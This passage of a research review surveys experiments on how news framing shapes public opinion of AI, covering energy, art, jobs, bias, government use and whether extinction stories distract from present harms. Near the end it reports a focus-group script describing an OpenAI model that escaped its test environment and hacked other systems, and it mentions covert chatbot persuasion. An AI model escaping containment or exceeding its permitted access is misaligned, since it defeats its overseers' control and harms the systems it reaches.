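The second and third rows are identical in the published text, including the p-values. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, so one of the rows may be wrong. The first row is safer to rely on.

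The articles had the largest effects on the questions closest to their contents. The researchers asked whether AI would be good for education and health care just after respondents had read about AI in schools and hospitals. The negative article lowered ratings on those questions by 13% of the scale's length, but changed views on regulation and on science in general by only about 4%. The researchers describe the change in views on science as a loss of trust, which may be too strong, since a person can trust scientists and still expect new inventions to cause new problems.

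Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used an even stronger negative text. Between January and May 2026, they gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three real articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. One article compared the future power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. They asked the participants about AI before and after the reading.

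Readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data fit a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in safety testing about 37 times better.

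Not every opinion changed. Views on whether AI will replace human workers stayed about the same, and it was unclear whether people became more worried about losing control of AI. The second result is surprising after a packet about catastrophe, but the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They also had no positive packet for comparison.

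In their main experiment, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, written either in language that described it as if it were human or in plainer language. For example, people read either that nobody understands how the models "think" or that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no clear difference to most answers. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style. If so, these texts may work partly by persuasion rather than framing. But the experiment tested only the effect of human-like wording, which does not clearly favour or oppose AI.

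### Why some effects are so much larger

These results are easier to compare if each gap between positive and negative texts is expressed as a share of the scale's length. A scale from 0 to 4 is four points long, and one from 1 to 7 is six.

| What differed between the texts | Place and date | Opinion measured | Gap in points | Share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph, averaged over all versions | Germany, August 2025 | Trust in AI for scientific information | 0.14 | 2% |
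| One sentence | US, March 2020 | Support for AI | 0.18 | 4.5% |
| One paragraph, with no description of the chatbot | Germany, August 2025 | Trust in AI for scientific information | 0.43 | 7% |
| Whole article | US, May 2024 | Support for developing AI | 0.91 | 15% |
| Whole article | US, May 2024 | Expected effects of AI | 1.20 | 20% |

The two American surveys are most fairly compared on support, where the gap between the positive and negative versions was 4.5% of the scale in the survey by Bingaman and colleagues and 15% in the Georgia State study, assuming that the printed figures for support are the correct ones. The p-values in the Georgia State study imply a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so its gap of 0.91 points is a standardised effect of about 0.5, roughly three times the 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues reported. If one reader of the positive article and one reader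 of the negative article were picked at random, the first would be more favourable about 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for the one-sentence frames Bingaman and colleagues used.

The year is unlikely to explain the difference. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so Americans knew more about AI in 2024 and should have been harder to sway. The German effects from 2025 were small again.

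Differences between the samples could explain part of the difference in results. Bingaman and colleagues surveyed US adults from a panel designed to represent the country, while the Georgia State researchers used a commercial panel matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. The Georgia State researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which probably made the average effect larger.

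An article's length matters, but the number of words that differ between versions is a better guide to its effect. Obozintsev's students and the German participants read full articles, but most of the text was the same in every version. In the Georgia State experiment, the positive and negative articles shared little besides the definition. Each also contained several arguments, so a reader unmoved by the one about schools might still respond to the one about health care.

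The large effect therefore most likely comes from the greater number of arguments and the closer match between the articles and the questions. The Georgia State researchers attribute it to the combination of frames and say they cannot tell which argument was responsible. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give similar groups of people one, three or five arguments in texts of equal length, then ask some questions that the texts had not covered.

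### Do negative articles change opinion more than positive ones?

Both articles changed readers' views in the Georgia State experiment. The negative article had twice the effect of the positive one on beliefs about AI's impact, and nearly three times the effect on support for AI development. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that an imbalance this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time.

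One possible cause is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news. A reader who learns that AI may improve diagnosis and cause serious errors might care more about the errors.

Another possible explanation is that readers already knew the benefits, so only the dangers were news to them. But by 2024 Americans were familiar with some of the dangers too. In a YouGov poll that March, 57% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 10% expected an increase. 42% expected AI to have negative effects on society as a whole, and 27% expected positive ones. The benefits may still have been better known than some of the article's other warnings, such as the loss of writing skills.

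Research on another technology favours negativity bias as an explanation. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* describes a survey experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most Americans knew little about the idea, so they could hardly have been tired of hearing about its benefits. Negative information affected support for a research programme more than positive information did, even though the researchers had designed the positive texts to be as positive as the negative texts were negative. The comparison with AI is imperfect because people may find altering the planet's sunlight alarming before they read any arguments.

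The negative article about AI may also simply have been more persuasive. The Georgia State researchers matched the two articles for length and subject, but readers may find an unfeeling robot more vivid than an efficient office. The imbalance could shrink or reverse if a study compared a dull warning with a moving account of a patient whose life AI had saved.

The other experiments on AI in general don't settle the question:

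- Bingaman and colleagues found no imbalance, since each frame's average was exactly 0.09 points from the control group's. But their margin of error was wide enough that the negative sentence could have caused the whole difference.
- Obozintsev found no clear effect of either frame, so there was nothing to compare.
- Silva Luna and colleagues had no group that read the article without either paragraph. Their results cannot show whether praise raised trust or warnings lowered it.
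- Hou and colleagues tested only a strongly negative packet.

The evidence that negative articles about AI influence readers more than positive ones comes mainly from one pair of articles. This is good evidence that such a difference can occur, but not enough to conclude that negative articles generally have twice the effect.

A simpler explanation for the imbalance on regulation may be that a list of dangers gives readers a reason to support regulation, while praise gives them little reason to oppose it. A reader can be convinced that AI will improve hospitals and schools and still want the government to check it. But Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that Americans who read a positive message about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation.

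## Does it matter which benefit or harm the story describes?

The choice of benefit or harm strongly affects what readers think about that topic, but has much less effect on what they think about AI in general. For example, people who read about AI and electricity change their views on AI and the environment more than readers of the general articles in the previous section changed their views on AI. Their views on regulation change less, and in some experiments not at all.

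### Energy

In 2025, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a positive message about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or nothing. They report a fall in support for regulation, but it is one of the experiment's smaller and less certain results.

The positive message said AI could cut buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative message, about AI systems such as ChatGPT, said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year.

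Respondents answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the difference from the control group.

| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | No detectable change | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
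| Would you prefer an AI thermostat to an ordinary one? | +11.2 | No detectable change |
| Will you use chatbots more in the next six months? | No detectable change | −9.3 |

In the first row, the gap between the two messages is 50 points, or a quarter of the scale. The largest gap in the Georgia State experiment was a fifth of its scale, though its articles were several times as long as these messages.

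The results on regulation are less clear. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of each change when they preregistered the study, so they used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. By that standard, the negative message raised support for regulation, but the positive message did not clearly lower it. Neither effect would be significant by the more common two-sided standard. However, support differed by nearly 10 points between the two message groups, and a rough calculation suggests that chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The messages therefore probably affected views on regulation, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from the positive message.

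The other results in the table varied more with the subject of each message than with its tone. People who had read about efficient buildings became keener on subsidies for AI-run heating and on AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines. People who had read about the electricity behind ChatGPT planned to use chatbots less, but their choice of thermostat did not change. The results also complicate the idea that bad news has a stronger effect than good news. The negative message had about 1.4 times the effect of the positive one on beliefs about the environment, but less than half the positive message's effect on support for subsidies.

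The message about buildings made people 8 points more willing to buy a chatbot subscription, which does not fit the other results. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers think of all AI as one category. But the same message did not make people expect to use chatbots more, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the increase could be due to chance.

Each text had one version that cited a scientist and another that cited a news article, and the two had similar effects on nearly every question. Readers of every version rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Perhaps reading a few figures on energy use made them realize how little they had known.

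### Art

A single social media post can also change opinion noticeably when the subject is new. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 American adults in December 2022, when AI image generators had been widely available for only a few months. About 200 people saw no post, and four groups of similar size each saw one real tweet:

- The founder of an AI company wrote that making AI art is real art, and described spending an hour and a half on his pictures.
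- An artist wrote that a new generator's pictures looked entirely human-made, and that he was extremely concerned.
- CNN reported that artists were furious to learn that their work had been used to train AI.
- The *New York Times* reported that an AI picture had won a prize at a state fair, and quoted both the accusation of cheating and the winner's defence.

The researchers then measured how much participants supported AI art and how strongly they believed that image generators will steal artists' styles and take their jobs. Both scales ran from 0 to 4. The table again shows the difference from the control group.

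| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that AI harms artists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real art | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| An artist's concern | −0.28 | +0.18 |
| Artists' outrage | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Both sides | −0.08 | +0.01 |

Only the first two figures for support are statistically significant. The gap between them is 0.51 points (13% of the scale), or about half a standard deviation. This is roughly three times the effect of the one-sentence frames that Bingaman and colleagues tested.

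Using real tweets made the experiment more lifelike, but the tweets differed in text, pictures and author. The founder's portraits may have persuaded people more than his argument did. The artist's calm concern appears to have worked better than the headline about furious artists, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The tweets changed support for AI art more clearly than they changed beliefs about harm to artists. Someone can come to like AI art more while remaining just as sure that it will take work from illustrators. The weighted-sum model from the first section predicts this when a text changes only the weights. The evidence is only suggestive, because beliefs about harm also moved slightly in the expected directions. When Brewer and colleagues compared the first two tweets with each other, those beliefs differed by a significant 0.32 points.

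The tweet with both sides had no detectable effect, which fits Silva Luna and colleagues' later finding that praise can offset warnings.

### Jobs

Forecasts of job losses can seem more or less frightening depending on how a writer breaks down the numbers. The preprint *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven online experiments in China with 260 to 322 people each. In most of them, participants read an invented forecast that AI will replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. Some then read a list of the industries affected, such as logistics, education and sales. Others read the list with a percentage for each industry, adding up to 58%.

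People who saw the percentages felt less threatened by AI in all seven experiments. In the six for which the preprint gives averages, the difference was between 0.39 and 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or roughly 7% to 11% of the scale's range. They also thought the job losses less likely. In one experiment, they were given a forecast of 59%, slightly worse than the other group's 58%, and still rated it less likely than the other group rated theirs.

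Wu and colleagues think people average the percentages instead of adding them, so a list of figures between 7% and 10% feels like a small risk. Another explanation is that the figures were confusing. In the English translation, participants read that about 8% of the jobs replaced by AI would come from logistics, which makes each figure a share of the lost jobs. A reader who noticed that the shares added up to 58% instead of 100% might reasonably trust the forecast less.

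The wording also affected what people supported and advised. In the sixth experiment, those who saw percentages were more supportive of AI research and public funding for it, averaging 5.25 against 4.68. In the seventh, participants imagined advising a friend on careers and rated jobs from 1 to 7. The percentages raised the average rating for jobs highly exposed to AI, such as insurance sales, from 3.17 to 3.70, and lowered it for less exposed jobs, such as interior design, from 5.08 to 4.85. Both groups still preferred the less exposed jobs by more than a point.

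These experiments compare two ways of presenting the same bad news, so they can't show whether it matters if the story is about AI replacing workers or helping them. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment that would test this with 1,500 participants, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. They planned to show people a video on how technology can replace workers, a video on how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. They would then ask about job prospects, redistribution and AI regulation, and offer a chance to sign up for training. They scheduled the survey for June 2026 but had posted no results in the registry by late October.

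### Near or distant future

Writers also choose whether to describe AI's effects as near or distant. People tend to think about distant events in general terms, such as whether the outcome would be desirable, and about near ones in practical terms, such as what could go wrong. By that reasoning, an article that lists benefits and drawbacks should leave a worse impression if it describes the next few years than if it describes the distant future. *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* (Choi, 2023) reports an online experiment designed around this idea. Participants read balanced news about AI with different time frames, so each group read about both benefits and drawbacks.

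Evidence on job losses suggests that how soon a harm is expected has a weak effect on attitudes. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang describe an experiment in which 2,440 American adults read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at different dates between 2026 and 2060. The experiment took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment*. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but had no meaningful effect on support for retraining and other government help, or on when people expected job losses to happen.

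The last of these results may explain the one before it. If people read that transformative AI could arrive in two years but don't change when they expect job losses, they have little new reason to want new policies. The experiment therefore shows that people are hard to convince about timing, but it is weaker evidence about what they would support if they were convinced.

### Government use and prior attitudes

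Information about a particular AI project may have little effect on people who already distrust such projects. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest report two Belgian experiments that tested whether a government could win trust by describing its safeguards. They first told all participants about three federal uses of AI: finding potholes, flagging suspicious tax returns, and tracking crowds through their mobile phones. Everyone also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and that it is not always clear how an AI program reaches a decision.

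The researchers then added different reassurances for different groups. The reassurances in the first experiment covered legal supervision, ethical rules and limits on data collection. Those in the second covered human review of every decision, checks for discrimination and secure data storage.

The groups differed little in their trust in the projects, support for them or willingness to share data. In the second experiment, the texts on discrimination and security seemed to help slightly, but Kleizen and colleagues do not consider that result robust.

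People's existing views predicted their answers far better. Those worried about privacy were less trusting, less supportive and less willing to share data in both experiments. Those concerned about discrimination were also less trusting and less supportive. When the researchers asked for comments, most participants drew on existing opinions or their own experience. One described losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between her and her mother.

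This does not prove that prior attitudes blocked the information. Worry about privacy and distrust of a project that tracks phones are nearly the same opinion, so one will predict the other whatever people read. The reassurances may also have been weak, because they came from the government, which distrustful readers have little reason to believe, and they promised only to limit harm, without offering a new benefit. Praise for a chatbot's abilities had a larger effect in the 2025 German experiment, although prior attitudes mattered there too.

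Prior attitudes also vary with how AI is used. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to be more supportive when AI seems to help human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Readers of a positive story about medical AI will therefore probably start out more supportive than readers of a positive story about police cameras. The review provides little evidence of how much either story would change opinion, because only about one in eight of the studies used a survey experiment.

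### Bias and fairness

Most of the texts so far are about what AI can do. Writers can also stress who is responsible for AI and whom it treats unfairly. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) contains the largest set of tests on these themes. The institute, a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to present social issues, was looking for messages that would build support for regulating AI.

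The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 short texts on 7,867 American adults in three surveys, with about 225 people per text. It published the surveys in May 2026 but dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, so they describe opinion around the time of ChatGPT's release.

Reading that AI "echoes" the biases of society raised people's agreement that biased AI causes harm, but by less than 2%, which was not significant. The increase was 6.5% when the text added that powerful people control AI and that it echoes their interests. Reading about the people who select data, write programs and interpret results lowered agreement that AI can function without humans, by between 4% and 6%.

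A plain definition of AI as a process that finds patterns in data corrected some misconceptions but did not teach readers that AI can be biased. The institute's published charts also show that the texts had no effect on support for policies such as compulsory audits and a right to sue AI companies, even though several of them ended with an explicit call for regulation.

Those charts cover only results that support the institute's advice. With 32 texts and at least five sets of questions for each, the institute could make about 160 comparisons with the control groups, and about eight would be significant by chance. It published 12 comparisons. It also reports that interview participants proposed more regulation after reading about power or about AI amplifying bias. But the interviews had no control group, and people may propose rules simply because an interviewer asks what should be done about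 a problem.

### Are concrete consequences more persuasive than general ones?

These experiments only partly support the assumption, often made by journalists, that a specific, personal story is more persuasive than a general claim. The texts on energy and art produced larger gaps than Bingaman and colleagues' one-sentence frames, but the questions also matched the texts more closely, which probably enlarged the effects, as in the Georgia State experiment.

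Two results count against the assumption. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, people who read a list of the industries that would lose jobs felt no more threatened than people who read only the total number of jobs lost, even though the list was more concrete. In the energy experiment, the negative message lowered readers' expectations for humanity by 10.5 points but their expectations for their own lives and work by only about 6 points each. The two personal effects were no longer statistically significant when Brodeur and colleagues did not adjust for background characteristics such as age and earlier AI use.

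None of the researchers tested the strongest kinds of personal story, such as one about a named worker who lost a job to AI or a forecast about the reader's own occupation. A fair test would give one group such a story and another group the same facts as statistics, then ask both groups what they think of AI in general.

### Do changed beliefs become policy views?

Changes in people's beliefs partly carry over to their views on policy, and how much depends on the policy. In the energy experiment, the gap between the positive and negative messages was 25% of the scale for beliefs about the environment, 11% for views on subsidies and 5% for views on regulation. In the Georgia State experiment, the negative article also changed expectations of AI far more than views on regulation.

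Beliefs seem to carry over to policy views best when the policy follows directly from the text. If AI saves energy in buildings, subsidising it there is an obvious next step. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants' views on funding AI research changed nearly as much as their sense of threat, but asking about that funding is close to asking whether someone likes AI. Deciding whether to support stricter rules requires further judgements, such as whether the government is competent and what the rules would cost, and a short text about electricity does not help with those. Many people also already favoured regulation. The control group in the energy experiment averaged 42 on the scale from −100 to +100, so there were fewer people left for a warning to persuade.

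A worried reader may also want a policy that the researchers did not ask about. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parliaments discuss AI and work, notes that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation, such as unemployment benefits, but not necessarily investment in skills. Other people would prefer to slow the technology down or regulate it. If the same article made two readers equally worried about their jobs, one might then want higher benefits and the other limits on AI, and researchers who asked only about retraining would miss both effects.

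## Do stories about human extinction distract people from present harms?

Stories about human extinction don't seem to make readers less worried about present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made readers think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. It is less clear whether such stories take up time and space that journalists and legislators would otherwise give to present problems.

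### The argument over distraction

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics objected that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from immediate harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

In a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editors of *Nature* argued that stories about human extinction distract people from present harms. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted by the philosopher Price, 2024, in *Big bang, low bar*). They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

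Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused company labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged the public and regulators not to be misled. Bender still held this view in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

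Price argues against choosing between the two kinds of risk, because governments will have to deal with both. He adds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue for discussing both.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into steps and found little evidence for several of them. For example, investment in AI rose while people were debating extinction, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

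Much of this dispute is about companies and governments, which are hard to experiment on. Researchers can more easily test whether readers care less about present harms right after seeing a story about extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test three times in 2024, with different participants each time. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

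Participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text. Depending on their group, all five were about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in how well or how dramatically they were written.

In February, the main question was how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi call this perceived capability. They came to suspect that the question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked about these separately:

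- **Likelihood:** how likely is the outcome within the next ten years?
- **Impact:** how significant would it be if it happened?

In June they asked about all three, to repeat the earlier tests and see whether people really distinguished between them.

The distinction matters because someone who reads about extinction might still be sure that AI will make hiring less fair, but feel that unfair hiring matters less by comparison. Only the question about impact would detect this kind of distraction.

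The table shows how people who read about existential risk differed from the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Opinion | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
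| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 6% to 7% of the length of the five-point scale. Most of the estimated effects on perceptions of immediate harms are also positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative effects. Readers told that AI might wipe out humanity may conclude that it is powerful enough to do lesser damage too.

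The exception is the 0.42 drop in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger.

In June, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps people gave any serious harm a high score, which left little room on the scale for a worse one. If so, the impact question is an insensitive measure of distraction.

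### How strong is the evidence against distraction?

The experiments make a large effect on readers' worries unlikely, but a small one is possible. Based on the June p-values, the headlines could have lowered the perceived likelihood or impact of immediate harms by up to about 0.2 points, or 2% of the scale's length. In a simple average of the May and June results, perceived impact fell by about 0.16 points, which could be due to chance.

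The two results for impact also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in May were British, and each person rated only one statement about each type of outcome, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, although a gap like this is more likely to arise by chance when researchers compare many results.

The paper's title is therefore stronger than its findings. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

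In the weighted-sum model from the first section, the weights add up to 1, so a story that puts more weight on extinction must take weight away from something else. The reader may think as badly of biased software as before but give it less weight when deciding what to support. The questions in these experiments could miss this kind of distraction because participants rated each harm separately and could give every one a 10. Asking them to rank the harms or divide a budget between them would be a closer test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings in February and May, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

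People can also pay less attention to a problem without worrying less about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys and counts of news and Twitter posts to study worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. With AI, people might likewise stay just as worried about biased software while newspapers and parliaments spend less time on it.

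*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the claim that extinction stories distract individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

### What journalists and legislators pay attention to

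Stories about extinction make up too little of the news to have displaced much coverage of present harms. In the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, only about 7% of the articles on AI's negative impacts mentioned existential risks. Even if each of those articles had replaced one on a present harm, most coverage of present harms would have remained. However, the 7% is an average over nearly three years, so extinction could still have dominated the front pages for a few months, such as in the spring of 2023.

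Differences between outlets don't clearly support the distraction hypothesis either. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental harms less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). Distraction could explain this pattern, but the outlets' politics could too.

Outlets' politics also seem to influence which AI harms they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 7,893 articles from American outlets. When covering the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable chatbots. Yet right-leaning outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Some of these articles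 included complaints of bias against conservatives. Interest in extinction evidently did not stop right-leaning outlets from covering present harms, though they chose different ones from left-leaning outlets.

American state governments have paid even less attention to extinction. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of 18 state committees on AI. None discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, whereas 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content and 44% discussed privacy. The committees treated risks in less depth than benefits, so if anything distracted them from present harms, it was probably enthusiasm for AI.

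Evidence from the US Senate is more mixed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on overseeing AI in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. This supports another complaint in the *Nature* editorial summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the debate. It doesn't show that these witnesses were invited because of talk of extinction, since legislators often call on an industry when they plan to regulate it.

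Critics can point more convincingly to the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

This evidence of how attention was divided doesn't show how it would have been divided if nobody had warned of extinction. Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking whether coverage of present harms, or hearings on them, fell in the weeks after a prominent warning.

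### A lecture and focus groups in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested messages that were longer and more persuasive than five headlines, but their designs were weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

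About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

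The talk had more effect on people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the expectation that new arguments matter most to people who have thought little about a subject, although the groups are very small.

The audience was also unusual, because people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The study had no control group, and people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may have felt pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers. Most importantly, Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms, so they couldn't have detected a change in concern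 about them.

The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) did hear about both kinds of risk together. In July and August 2026, the research firm tested messages in favour of AI safety rules on conservative and liberal men and women. The messages began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophic ones. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it.

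In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example made catastrophe seem plausible.

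That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the focus groups can't confirm it. Engagious had no control group, and its summary gives no group sizes or scores. Between rounds, it also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. It didn't report trying the topics in the opposite order, so it is unclear whether starting with present harms helped.

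If Engagious is right about real examples, Hoes and Gilardi's results may be out of date in one respect. Their participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones in 2024, before they could have read about an incident like this. Repeating the experiment with such a story could test whether a more believable catastrophe distracts people more from present harms.

Even then, readers might not have to choose between policies. In the July groups, people supported Engagious' six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included compulsory incident reports and a way to shut AI down in a crisis.

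## How far can these experiments be trusted, and do their effects last?

The experiments are good evidence that a text can change what people say about AI, because participants were randomly assigned their texts. They are weaker evidence of how much the news changes opinion in everyday life. Participants had to read texts they might otherwise have skipped, and they usually answered questions within minutes of reading. In similar experiments on other subjects, more than half of the effect was gone about ten days later.

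### Readers who would have skipped the article

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what participants read. This forced exposure makes news look more influential than it is, because an article cannot directly change the opinion of someone who never opens it. The average effect in these experiments can also differ from the effect on people who would choose to read the article. They may react less because they already know the arguments, or more because they care more about AI.

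Researchers can find out by letting some participants choose. In November 2017, for example, American political scientists ran an experiment on news about legalising marijuana. They randomly assigned half of their respondents to read an article from Fox News, one from MSNBC or one about grocery shopping, and let the other half choose among the three.

In a hypothetical experiment with two texts, a negative article about AI and a recipe, participants rate their support for AI from 1 to 7 after reading.

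| Group | What people read | Average support for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned the recipe | Everyone reads the recipe | 4.00 |
| Free to choose | 20% read the article, 80% the recipe | 3.96 |
| Assigned the article | Everyone reads the article | 3.48 |

In a comparison of only the two assigned groups, the article lowers support by an average of 0.52 points. Support among the people who were free to choose was 0.04 points lower than in the recipe group, only because a fifth of them picked the article. The article therefore lowered those readers' support by an average of 0.2 points (0.04 divided by 0.2). It would have lowered support by 0.6 points among the people who preferred the recipe, but in everyday life they would never have seen it. The calculation assumes that an article has the same effect on people whether they choose it or have to read it.

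Research on persuasion by chatbots suggests that effects can be much larger in survey experiments than outside them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot shifted people's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Newspapers can't force anyone to read an article either, but the tenfold difference can't be applied to news, because the two chatbot treatments also differed in how openly they argued.

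### Do participants try to please the researchers?

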